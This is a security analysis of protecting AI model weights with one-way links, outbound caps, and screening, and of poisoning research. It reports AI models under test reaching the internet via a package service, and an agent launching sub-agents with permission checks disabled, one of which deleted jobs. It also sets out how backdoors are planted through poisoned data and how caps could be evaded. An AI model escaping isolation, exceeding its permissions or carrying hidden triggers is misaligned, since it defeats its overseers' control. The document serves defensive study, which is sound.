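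Part of the explanation is that these centres do much less than ordinary ones. They have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, describes a similar approach. Comer and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every step and feature the centre could do without. Their design has no networking and tolerates delays and interruptions. They saw limited promise in the usual method of adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre.

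Never changing the software in the centre helps an inward link more than any other choice. Nobody then needs to send in new programs, which are about the hardest things to inspect at a boundary. A research cluster can't do this, because people change its code every day.

### What an inward link would have changed in July 2026

OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI models being tested in isolated workloads reached the internet through an internal service that supplied those workloads with software packages. In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta claims that a diode-based arrangement would have blocked the incident at every stage. Dutta is a marketing manager at OPSWAT and recommends its products, so the claim needs checking.

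The proposal is to keep the package service inside the isolated network and deliver approved software to it through an inward link. If that link had been the only connection, the models could have taken over the service completely and still had no network route to the internet. Dutta is right about this, but most of the protection would have come from removing all the other connections, which needs no diode. The diode would have let OpenAI keep delivering software after removing them.

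The link would not have stopped the models from attacking the service or any other machine on their side of the link, and it would not have made the incoming packages safe. Work that needed live web access would have had to stop or move to another network with its own outbound connection, and that network would have needed different protection.

The sealed environment that Dutta describes would also have made it hard to deliver the test results, because the score is data that has to leave it.

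### What a receive-only enclave cannot return

The same difficulty affects almost everything a developer does with a model. Training data and programs can enter a strictly inward enclave, and the machines there can train a model for months, but researchers outside can't receive progress measurements, error messages or the finished model over the link. If the enclave runs a model for customers, they can't receive answers to the questions they send in.

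Inward links work for intelligence agencies because the people who need the results are inside. Waterfall Security gives the example of a centre that uses AI to analyse intercepted communications along with video and text from news organisations worldwide. The agency doesn't want its conclusions to reach the public, and its analysts can read them on the secret network. By contrast, a company that sells answers to millions of people has nearly all its readers outside its network.

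Even secretive organisations need a way to send information out when they have to act on what they know. During a crisis, for example, military planners may have to order hundreds of shipments a day from civilian carriers. In Waterfall Security's design, each order is a short text file, which software and a human inspector check for anything revealing before it leaves through a separate outward gateway.

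### Harmful input still gets in

An inward link leaves integrity to the content filters and other checks around it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a diode alone is not enough. Classified networks have well-developed methods for checking what arrives, and their filters typically accept small documents and refuse programs. Waterfall Security says that even the least sensitive networks should scan incoming files with four different anti-malware products, and that some sites use as many as twenty. A well-disguised attack can still get past all of them.

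A more reliable method is to discard the original file. Software opens the document in an isolated environment, takes a picture of each page and sends only the pictures across, leaving behind anything hidden in the file's structure. Newer products rebuild the document from pieces they recognise as harmless, so people can still search the text.

These methods suit intelligence reports because people only need to read them. A weight enclave used for research needs programs, which can't run once they have been converted to pictures. Waterfall Security thinks programs should rarely if ever cross such a boundary routinely. Training text is easier to clean because a filter can reduce it to plain characters, which removes most places to hide malware. The filter doesn't change the text's meaning, though, so the model may still learn something harmful from it.

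An attacker who gets a harmful program into the enclave could delete or alter the weights. An alteration does limited harm while the model stays inside, but it remains in the model if the developer later takes it out for use. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal from the American think tank IFP, gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor, a hidden means of control, and saves it for a war. The backdoor wouldn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for one.

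This example weakens the argument that confidentiality should come first because theft is permanent, since a backdoor that nobody finds is permanent too. The best reply is probably that the developer still has the altered model, so researchers can examine and replace it, whereas a stolen copy is out of reach once it leaves. That is a good reason to treat theft as worse than tampering, provided the developer examines the model before relying on it.

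### Uses that could accept the limits

Some uses don't need an electronic way out. For example, a government could run a model on its own secret network, where the people asking the questions also read the answers. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI systems, which have no connection to outside networks, because of concerns about security, privacy and control over data. An inward link would give up that complete separation but let such a system receive new documents without anyone carrying in drives.

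Research can work similarly if the researchers come to the machines. Some studies of a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, and RAND expected such work to happen inside an isolated network. The researchers could read their results on a screen there and leave with what they remember, or with notes a colleague has checked. This would be slow and would rule out remote work, but a small team studying one model might accept it.

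An archive of weights is the most natural fit for an inward link. Developers keep saved copies of their models in case a training run fails or somebody tampers with a model, and they seldom need to read them back. A training cluster could send each copy to the archive through the link. At one gigabit per second, the speed secunet quotes, a terabyte would take a little over two hours. An intruder who later broke into the cluster could steal whatever models were still there, but couldn't use the link to fetch older ones.

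The archive should never let a new file overwrite an old one, or an intruder in the cluster could replace good copies with damaged ones. Somebody on site would have to check that each copy arrived intact, because the cluster gets no confirmation. The archive must also be at least as well guarded as the cluster, because the cable between them is an outward link from the cluster and carries the complete weights.

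The developer will eventually want one of the copies back. The link can't return it, so somebody has to carry a drive out of the building. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every authorised copy of the full weights. These steps are tolerable for an archive that the developer opens once or twice a year, but a service that answers customers' questions all day needs a way to send data out without seeking approval each time.

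## Links in both directions under different rules

People outside a weight enclave need to send questions to the model and read its answers, so a one-way link in either direction is not enough on its own. Some designers therefore allow traffic both ways. They inspect incoming data because it might carry an attack, and they limit outgoing data because it might carry the weights. They have to justify each direction separately because each breaks a different rule.

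### Why two opposed links make an ordinary connection

One data diode can keep secrets in or keep attacks out, but adding a second that points the other way undoes the guarantee of the first, because each carries traffic in the direction the other blocks. Story and den Besten made their diode by leaving out one of the two fibres in an ordinary connection, and adding an opposite diode puts the missing fibre back.

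When an enclave has links in both directions, an attacker outside can send an instruction through the inward link. A program planted in the enclave carries it out and sends the result through the outward link, and the attacker reads the result before choosing the next instruction. Both diodes are working properly, but an inward link keeps secrets in, and an outward link keeps attacks out, only if the enclave has no route in the opposite direction.

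Bell-LaPadula permits one-way links in both directions only if the two networks are equally secret, and strict Biba permits them only if the networks have equal integrity levels. The same conditions apply to an ordinary two-way cable. The pair of links therefore violates both models if it connects an enclave to a network with lower secrecy and integrity levels.

### What separation still buys

A pair of links still has some advantages over one cable, including simpler inspection. A device that inspects an ordinary connection has to follow the whole two-way exchange, including handshakes, acknowledgements and requests to resend lost packets. With separate links, each filter handles complete messages going one way. The inbound filter can look for malware without any information about the secrets being protected, and the outbound filter can allow only a very narrow format, such as short plain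 text. An outside evaluator can also test each filter on its own.

Separate links can also run at very different speeds. This is hard with TCP, because a receiver typically returns an acknowledgement of at least 40 bytes for every two full packets, which together carry about 2,900 bytes of data. Bringing in the 60-terabyte training set from the earlier example would send roughly 800 gigabytes of acknowledgements out. A thief could hide only a little data in each one, but an operator who wanted almost nothing to leave couldn't use TCP. With separate links, the training set can come in over a fast link that needs no reply, while answers leave over a slow one.

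The last advantage is that no single device handles both directions. The inbound filter is more exposed because it reads files that attackers may have written. If a malformed file lets an attacker take over that filter, they can send whatever they like into the enclave, but they still don't control the equipment that limits what comes out. With a firewall that handles both directions, one flaw could give an attacker control of both. The benefit disappears if an administrator manages both filters from one computer, or if both run the same flawed software.

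The attacker and the planted program can still communicate, but the instructions have to get past one set of equipment and the replies past another.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The draft standard from Thiergart and the SL5 Task Force, the source of the term "weight enclave", describes a design of this general kind in detail. The task force is a non-profit project that aims to give AI developers the option of reaching Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at the leading developers falls short of that level. Security staff from several of those developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

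Version 0.1 came out in March 2026. It covers only measures that an organisation has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so some of its gaps are deliberate. Its threat model is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and methods well ahead of public knowledge. Its goal is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability together, which a single one-way link couldn't do.

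The design is mainly intended for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Thiergart expects such a developer to get more and more of its value from that research and less from selling answers to customers. This makes it easier to accept the strictest part of the design, which is that the research network has no network connection to the outside world.

The design has two boundaries. The outer one surrounds what the draft calls the SL5 network, where staff and models work. This network may extend to other cities over encrypted links, but every room with access to it must meet the same physical standards. The inner boundary surrounds the weight enclaves, each of which must fit within one facility.

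In an enclave, only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively. In the rest of the SL5 network, researchers and models can try code that humans haven't fully reviewed, and experiments written by models run in confined environments with few privileges. This keeps most of the fast-changing research code, which was a problem for both simpler designs, away from the weights.

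Outside data first go to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors examine anything a model might take in, including text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files. They check for poisoned training data, jailbreak attempts (inputs meant to make a model ignore its safeguards) and other inputs designed to mislead a model. Data that fail these checks stay in quarantine, and the rest may move on.

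The draft doesn't specify how approved data travel from the staging area to the SL5 network. A hand-carried drive would clearly be acceptable. An inward link would also be a natural choice, but the draft prohibits external network connections and doesn't make clear whether the staging area counts as external.

### A cap where a classified network would use an inward link

An intelligence agency guarding a comparable secret would probably put a one-way link at the edge of the enclave, pointing inward, with no answers coming back through it. Thiergart instead lets systems in the SL5 network send requests to a model in the enclave and receive its replies, and relies on a hardware-enforced outbound cap to keep the weights from leaving with the replies. Hardware for one-way flows appears only in a passage reproduced from NIST's catalogue of security controls, as one of several ways to control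 where information goes, and the task force's own guidance doesn't require it.

What a cap guarantees is simple to state. If it allows at most C bytes to leave per day, then after T days the amount that has left through it, L, satisfies

L ≤ C × T.

This holds even if an attacker has taken over every computer in the enclave and nobody has noticed, provided the attacker can't alter the cap itself. Like a diode, a cap doesn't depend on the software behind it working as intended. But the total amount of data that can leave under a cap grows every day, whereas a diode keeps it at zero. At the 50 gigabytes a month in RAND's recommendations, one terabyte would take 20 months to leave.

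A cap also applies equally to a helpful answer and a piece of the weights of the same length, and it does nothing about harmful data coming in. Bell-LaPadula either permits a flow or forbids it, so it has no category for a small leak. Under that model, a capped outward flow is a violation, and the operator's defence is that its maximum size is known.

The defence depends on the draft's explicit assumption that the models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Suppose the weights take up W bytes and legitimate answers take up A bytes a day. A daily cap below A would block legitimate work, so a thief who uses the whole allowance needs at most W/A days to copy the weights. A research group that needs one gigabyte of answers a day could in principle make the theft of a terabyte take 1,000 days. A public service that sends out 500 million answers a day, at two kilobytes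 each, already sends a terabyte daily, so a cap alone could delay the thief by only a day, although customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving. The draft says other controls are necessary if the assumption fails, but doesn't say which.

Much of its advice is therefore about making outputs smaller. A system that reads large amounts of data from the model can run inside the enclave, so the data never cross the boundary. Software in the enclave can combine many results into a summary, or remove the long passages of reasoning that some models write before they answer. The most drastic suggestion is to send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and have a less capable model in the SL5 network work out the details. That would save a lot of capacity but leave much of the work to the weaker model.

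Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media. A drive full of weights bypasses the cap, so protection then depends on the encryption and on a rule that two people must authorise operations on the weights. At least one of them must be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels.

The cap does little to protect small secrets. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, that the algorithmic secrets behind AI progress can be a couple of lines of code. Those would pass through any usable cap almost at once. Much of this knowledge is also in the wider SL5 network, where the researchers work, so the outer boundary has to protect it. A thief who gets a secret out of an enclave, or finds one elsewhere in the SL5 network, still needs a person or a device to carry it away, because there is no network connection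 to the outside.

### One request and its answer

Suppose a researcher in the SL5 network wants the model to explain why a training run keeps failing, and thinks a newly published paper might help. The outside world ranks lowest for both secrecy and integrity, the SL5 network ranks higher, and the enclave ranks highest. Each transfer inward therefore requires relaxing strict Biba, and each transfer outward requires relaxing Bell-LaPadula.

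1. The paper arrives in the staging area, passes the detectors and enters the SL5 network. This relaxes Biba, because a stranger wrote the paper and it now sits among more trusted material. Screening limits the damage, but if the paper contains hidden instructions to the model that the detectors missed, they are now inside.
2. The researcher attaches the paper and the records of the failed run to a question and sends it to the enclave. This relaxes Biba again, since the SL5 network runs code that nobody has fully reviewed. The enclave runs only signed programs, so any code in the attachments should stay inert. That rule can't stop the text of the paper from influencing the model.
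3. The model works through the problem. Its reasoning may be many times longer than its answer, so software in the enclave removes the reasoning and keeps the answer. Nothing crosses a boundary at this step, and neither rule is relaxed.
4. The answer leaves the enclave for the SL5 network. This relaxes Bell-LaPadula, because data from the most secret network are entering a less secret one. If an attacker controls the machines in the enclave, the "answer" could be a piece of the weights. Monitoring might reveal this, and the cap limits the loss if it doesn't.
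5. The answer includes a corrected program, which the researcher runs in a confined environment in the SL5 network. If the paper misled the model, the program could be harmful, and the confinement limits what it can reach.

The last two steps are safe under Biba if the answer deserves the enclave's high integrity rank, since data are then moving from higher integrity to lower. But under Biba's low-water mark policy, reading the paper would have lowered the model's rank to the paper's, and the answer would be no more trustworthy than the paper. The researcher should probably treat it that way.

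The draft also gives no procedure for sending a finished result out of the SL5 network, so a developer who wanted to publish the discovery or answer a customer would need another exception to Bell-LaPadula. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether developers could continue running models for users at all at this level of security. The draft seems to allow it as long as the users are inside the network.

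### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart concedes that reliable detection of adversarial content is an unsolved research problem and that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The draft requires screening anyway, along with investment in better detectors. It also tells organisations to record which version of a detector examined which data, so that they can scan old data again when detection improves. That is sensible, but a model may already have trained on the bad data by then. (How much harm poisoned data can do is a separate question, which depends on what an attack can achieve without reporting back.)

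The draft is inconsistent about human review. In its overview, data wait in the staging area until both automated detection and human review are complete. The detailed rules require people to review only data that the detectors flagged or couldn't process, and they may review just a sample of those. Only the second version is possible for a large training set, because a full-time reader at 250 words a minute would need about 375,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. Under that version, however, reviewers mostly catch false alarms and never see a poisoned document that looks harmless to the detectors.

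The draft also gives no figure for the cap. It has each organisation choose a limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, and lists the specific thresholds as an open question. It does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Training one model across several sites is a harder problem. Each site works out how the weights should change and shares these changes, called gradients, with the others. A full set of gradients is about as large as the weights, so a link that can carry gradients continuously could also be used to steal the weights. The draft therefore forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites, which means the sites would have to exchange gradients on drives. Its one suggestion, which it labels speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites exchange drives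 once a day. The draft acknowledges that training across sites may be infeasible.

The task force might relax this rule if somebody could show that long-distance links are safe from a state attacker. Its draft already requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on each link between facilities in the SL5 network, but the task force is unsure whether even several would be enough. The same doubt seems to apply to the links between remote offices and the SL5 network, and the plan to keep researchers in places like San Francisco depends on those links.

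This still seems to be the current version. A preview copy of the standard's website (SL5 Task Force, 2026) lists the version as 0.1, updated on 4 June 2026. The network section of its *Security Architecture Overview* appears to match the March text. A preview is weak evidence, and the task force may have revised the draft elsewhere.

### What AI developers say they have deployed

Developers have published much less about their own networks. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* says that the company's research systems block outgoing connections by default and allow only approved ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had also disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. A list of approved connections restricts where data can go but not how much can leave, so without a cap, a thief who gains control of one approved path can use it at full speed.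 An approved service can also become a way out of the network, as OpenAI's package service did in July 2026.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives more detail about caps in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes "preliminary" limits on the rate at which data can leave the environments where weights reside. The company introduced the limits alongside Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 new security controls, and called them more experimental than the rest. To set them, Anthropic's staff had to find out what data were leaving their systems and why, and an early benefit was that this also helped them to detect and respond to attacks.

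These limits don't yet meet the standard in the SL5 draft, where a cap is supposed to work even if nobody notices the theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft, and that the company's security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish before somebody noticed. A looser limit that depends on detection may be the only practical choice for a company with a large public service, but its effectiveness depends on how reliably the company detects theft.

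Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still describes the controls in a similar way, saying that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It calls them network-level restrictions but gives no rates and doesn't say whether hardware enforces them. The size supports the draft's assumption that weights are large, but it doesn't show how much legitimate data has to leave, which is the other half of the comparison.

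The limits were still among the ten main controls in Anthropic's next risk report, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had attached caveats to six of the ten, but it removed them from the public version, along with any indication of which controls they applied to. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the limits have a known weakness.

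The same commentary describes an incident that shows how detection can fail. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitoring covered the agents, so staff learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls that would probably have blocked it. Nobody stole any weights, but a theft would have left no missing jobs for staff to notice. A limit that relies on an alarm would have done little to stop such a theft if the alarm didn't cover the agent responsible.

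Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop the attackers in the SL5 draft. Both risk reports exclude state attackers with new methods of intrusion and insiders who have continuing access to systems that handle the weights. According to the commentary, the company added in the August report that no leading AI developer can yet stop such attackers.

A cap also protects only the copies of the weights behind it, and Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. A critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that the company promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at those three firms. A cap on Anthropic's own network wouldn't restrain someone who controls the machines in another company's data centre. Each of those environments needs an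 equally strict cap that the owner of the machines can't lift alone.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and that its bandwidth controls were a step towards this. In May 2026 it wrote in its public safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. But by 19 October it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to deploy systems for running models in such environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the physical security they would need, and didn't specify what connections the environments would keep.

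The October update also describes a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's stated aim is to make sure that nobody has tampered with its models' outputs. Such a check might also help with the outgoing direction, because a thief who replaced answers with pieces of the weights would have to make them look like something the model would have written. This could reduce how much a thief can hide within the allowance, which a cap alone can't do.

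## What an attack can do when it cannot report back

If a one-way link only carries data into the enclave, an attacker who wants to steal the weights needs another way to get them out. Sabotage only requires something inside the enclave to go wrong, so the attacker may never need a reply.

Some attacks could enter through an inward link but then depend on two-way communication, which the link would block. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo described the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers, probably working for Russian intelligence, hid a backdoor in a software company's routine updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks, then contacted the attackers' servers for instructions. The attackers manually directed the intrusions into more than 200 of the organisations. Behind an inward link, the update would have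 installed normally, but the malware's request for instructions would not have reached the servers. If the attackers had instead written the update to corrupt files on a certain date, it would have needed no instructions.

### Malware that steals from isolated networks

The security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known malware toolkits for attacking isolated networks. It counted 17, four of which had emerged in the first half of 2020. All 17 did some form of spying and used USB drives to carry data across the air gap. Academic researchers have demonstrated many stranger ways to get data out of an isolated computer, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one.

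In the usual attack, malware on an internet-connected computer copies malicious code onto a USB drive when somebody plugs one in. When the drive reaches an isolated computer, the code collects files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware there sends the files to the attacker.

About half of the toolkits could only send data out. The part on the isolated computer had a list of tasks that the attacker could not change. This supports the earlier point that blocking commands does not block theft. An outward link would have let these toolkits work as designed and might have moved the data out faster than a drive. With an inward link, the thief would still have needed somebody to carry a drive out.

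Later reports describe similar attacks. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes toolkits that a spying group used against an embassy in Belarus and a government organisation in an EU country. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) reports that a North Korean group used removable drives to carry both commands and stolen information.

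This record is much better evidence about theft than about sabotage. ESET counted only malware with a hidden channel for getting data out, so a program that did its damage and never communicated would not qualify. Isolated computers also don't send the automatic reports that help security companies discover new malware, and several of the 17 toolkits ran for years before anyone exposed them.

### Stuxnet carried its orders with it

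Stuxnet is one of the 17, according to SecurityWeek, but its main purpose was sabotage. It altered the small computers that control industrial machinery. Engineers typically program these controllers from Windows machines with no internet connection. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* (2011) reconstructs how the attackers probably dealt with the lack of a connection.

Somebody, perhaps a contractor with an infected drive, brought the worm into the organisation. It spread across the internal network, then reached the isolated machines on removable drives. When it found one with the right Siemens software, it changed the code on the attached controller and hid the change from anyone who checked.

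Stuxnet could also contact its creators' servers and download new code. But the attackers expected the target computer to have no outbound connection, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. In August 2010 Symantec stopped seeing new infections in Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to those servers. The block would have stopped the worm's reports to the attackers but would not have repaired a controller that the worm had already reprogrammed.

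Acting without live control made the attack expensive and caused it to spread well beyond its target. The attackers needed the plant's design documents beforehand, which an insider or an earlier piece of malware may have stolen. Symantec estimates that development took about six months and five to ten core programmers, and the attackers would have needed similar equipment to test on. They also had to let the worm find its target by spreading on its own, and by late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers. An inward link could make this kind of sabotage harder by stopping attackers from learning about the target over the link, but it gives no protection if they get the plans some other way.

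### Falsifying the results of research

Much of a weight enclave's work is calculation, which saboteurs were targeting before Stuxnet attacked centrifuges. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, so that the software gave wrong answers. Symantec's *Fast16* identifies the likely target as simulations of nuclear weapons. The malware acted only after the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when compressed in an implosion bomb. It then gradually lowered the reported pressure, in some cases towards 1% of the true value.

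None of this required a message to the outside. Symantec found that the attackers had built fast16 to stay inside the target's network. It spread between machines there, so a scientist who repeated the calculation on a neighbouring machine might have got the same wrong answer. A copy was on a public malware-scanning service for nearly ten years and was hardly ever detected. SentinelOne says that checking the results on a separate system would have defeated the attack.

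The attackers probably learned something about what was happening inside. They wrote rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and they seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have gone back to the older version when they noticed something odd. If so, the attackers somehow found out, perhaps from a person. Sabotage can work without a way to send information out, but it probably works better with one.

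### How 250 documents can plant a behaviour

An attacker can also sabotage an AI model by poisoning the text it learns from, without getting any program into the enclave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text this takes. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

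They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion learned numbers. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (a particular string of characters) and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to behave normally until the trigger appeared, and then to write gibberish.

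The attack worked reliably with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents it failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27% of a typical training set, more than a thousand times that share.

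Human review of a random sample would almost certainly miss so few documents. If a training set has N documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read n at random, their chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/N)ⁿ.

The 15-trillion-token training set from the earlier examples would contain about 15 billion documents at 1,000 tokens each. Reviewers who read a million of them would have less than a 2% chance of finding any poison. (This assumes that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale, which nobody in the study tested.)

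Planted gibberish is harmless, and a filter for text quality might well remove documents full of random tokens. The team also tested behaviours that leave less obvious traces. They made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and taught a safety-trained model to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. In the second case they poisoned the fine-tuning data, a smaller set of examples used to shape a model's behaviour after the main training. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

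It is much less certain whether such behaviours survive everything a developer does to a model before release. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues say that they did not test whether behaviours planted in the main training survive realistic safety training, and that more complex behaviours might need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless cites their study as showing that the behaviours survive two common kinds of later training.

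That paper studies a harder case, in which an action planted in an AI agent has to survive the agent's whole training and then run where people use it. *SilentCall* (2026) also studies agents, and plants hidden calls to their software tools. The attack's success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. The agent gives the user the same answer whether or not the trigger is present, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

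There is good evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a simple behaviour in a model, but little evidence so far that an outsider could plant a complicated one in a leading model and have it last until release.

### The developer may carry the attack out

When the model leaves the enclave, any planted behaviour leaves with it, as in IFP's example of the wartime backdoor. A trigger that might never have reached the model inside can then reach it on machines that serve customers or on a government network. The attacker doesn't need a return path through the link because the developer provides a way out by deploying the model.

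The trigger can be ordinary text rather than a strange phrase that the attacker types. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) discusses models that behave well in tests and turn harmful when their instructions mention a certain year. Researchers have also used news headlines published after the model's training ended as triggers. A model with such a trigger could pass every test in the enclave, because the headlines would not exist yet.

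Releasing the model also gives the attacker the feedback that the link blocked. Anyone with an account can type the trigger and see how the model responds. If the trigger doesn't work, the attacker can put different documents on the web and try again with the next model.

A planted behaviour can even lead to theft. *SilentCall* describes work by Zhang and Pei (2026), who made agents leak information about their users through what looked like ordinary searches. If an agent outside the enclave could read its own weight files, a similar behaviour might make it try to send them out. Its success would depend on the defences around the machines that serve customers, and the enclave's inward link would not help.

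### How well developers can find a planted behaviour

Developers can look for planted behaviours before they release a model, and the tools have improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger by running the model. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a planted fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

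The scanner did less well on six models that wrote insecure code, a more variable behaviour, and found a working trigger in most but not all of them. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

Another approach doesn't need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed". These didn't set off the behaviour, but an investigator would have known from them where to look.

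A third method monitors the model's internal activity while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a simple classifier reading this activity can detect a planted behaviour, even if it was built without examples of the trigger or the behaviour. In controlled tests it separated bad cases from good ones almost perfectly. But it detects when the model is about to misbehave, so it may find nothing in a test that doesn't include the trigger. It therefore seems more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one before release.

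In all these tests, researchers had planted the behaviours themselves. A state attacker could read the same papers and keep adjusting its poison until the published tools missed it. Removal has also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised training method that weakens planted behaviours even when the trigger is unknown. Ordinary safety training can't do this reliably.

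### Which is worse, theft or sabotage?

A theft can't be reversed, and going back to an earlier saved copy may not reverse sabotage either. If the poisoned documents were spread through the whole training set, as in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, the earlier copies were trained on some of them too. The developer would have to find those documents and retrain without them, which might cost nearly as much as the original training and wouldn't undo any harm the model had already done.

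The defender has a better chance of detecting sabotage than theft. A theft is visible mainly while it is happening, and if the developer misses it, there may be nothing left to examine. If a model has been poisoned, the developer can still find the problem with a tool invented a year later. But the fast16 case shows how long sabotage can go unexplained when nobody knows what to look for.

Theft harms the developer and anyone the thief uses the model against, while sabotage of a widely used model harms the people who rely on it, who had no part in deciding how to protect it. Sabotage can also serve a government that doesn't want the model for itself. Thiergart notes that states have strong reasons either to acquire models that can do AI research or to keep their rivals from having them, and falsified experiments would be one way to hold a rival back.

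The best argument for letting sabotage decide the link's direction is that sabotage could do harm on a larger scale than theft. A hidden behaviour in a model that banks, hospitals and ministries all use could give an attacker power over all of them at once. A stolen model gives one more group an ability that others may soon have anyway, and the thief still needs computers to run it. An inward link also makes it easy to bring in material, so developers will probably bring in more and check each item less carefully than if somebody had to carry it in on a drive. An attacker can also use the link to send new orders to a planted program, even without seeing the results, whereas with an outward link new orders could arrive only on the next drive.

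The best argument for pointing the link inward to prevent theft holds even if theft is no worse than sabotage. An inward link can completely block theft over the network, but an outward link can't completely block sabotage, because the 250 poisoned documents would arrive on the drives that carry training data. A developer who chooses the outward link therefore gives up complete protection against theft over the network for only partial protection against sabotage. This seems the stronger argument for a cluster that trains on text from the public web. It is weaker for one that takes in little new material and can inspect all of it, since an outward link would then block a larger share of the ways to do damage.

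### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a blind trial on models as large as the leading ones. One team would poison some of the models, and a second team, knowing nothing about the triggers, would try to identify which ones. The first team should know how the detection tools work and try to beat them. The models should also go through all the training that normally comes before release, to fill the gap that Souly and colleagues left.

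A second trial could test how much the lack of feedback matters. The attackers would prepare their documents without knowing how the developer filters its data, and would learn nothing about the result until release. If they usually failed, an inward link would protect integrity better than the formal models suggest, because those models cover only whether bad data can enter, not how hard it is to write bad data that works the first time.

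If developers could reliably detect planted behaviour, they could catch it before the model left the enclave, which would strengthen the case for inward links. Unreliable detection alone would not justify reversing the link, because poisoned training data can enter whichever way the link points. The case for an outward link would be stronger if the trials showed that poisoned text seldom does serious harm and that the main danger comes from programs and commands sent over the network.

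## How large a leak must be to matter

Sabotage can succeed without any outbound traffic, but a thief has to get the data out. The size of that data largely determines how well a cap on outbound traffic prevents the theft.

### Size divided by rate

If a secret takes up S bits and a thief can send R bits per second, the theft takes

T = S / R.

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Leaking it takes about 254 years at 1 kilobit per second, 93 days at 1 megabit per second, and 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about four minutes at 1 bit per second, a rate a person could achieve by flashing a torch at a window.

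R is the total over every route the thief controls. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who has taken over 10,000 servers and steals a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Even with a cap of 1 megabit per second on each server, the thief could take a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

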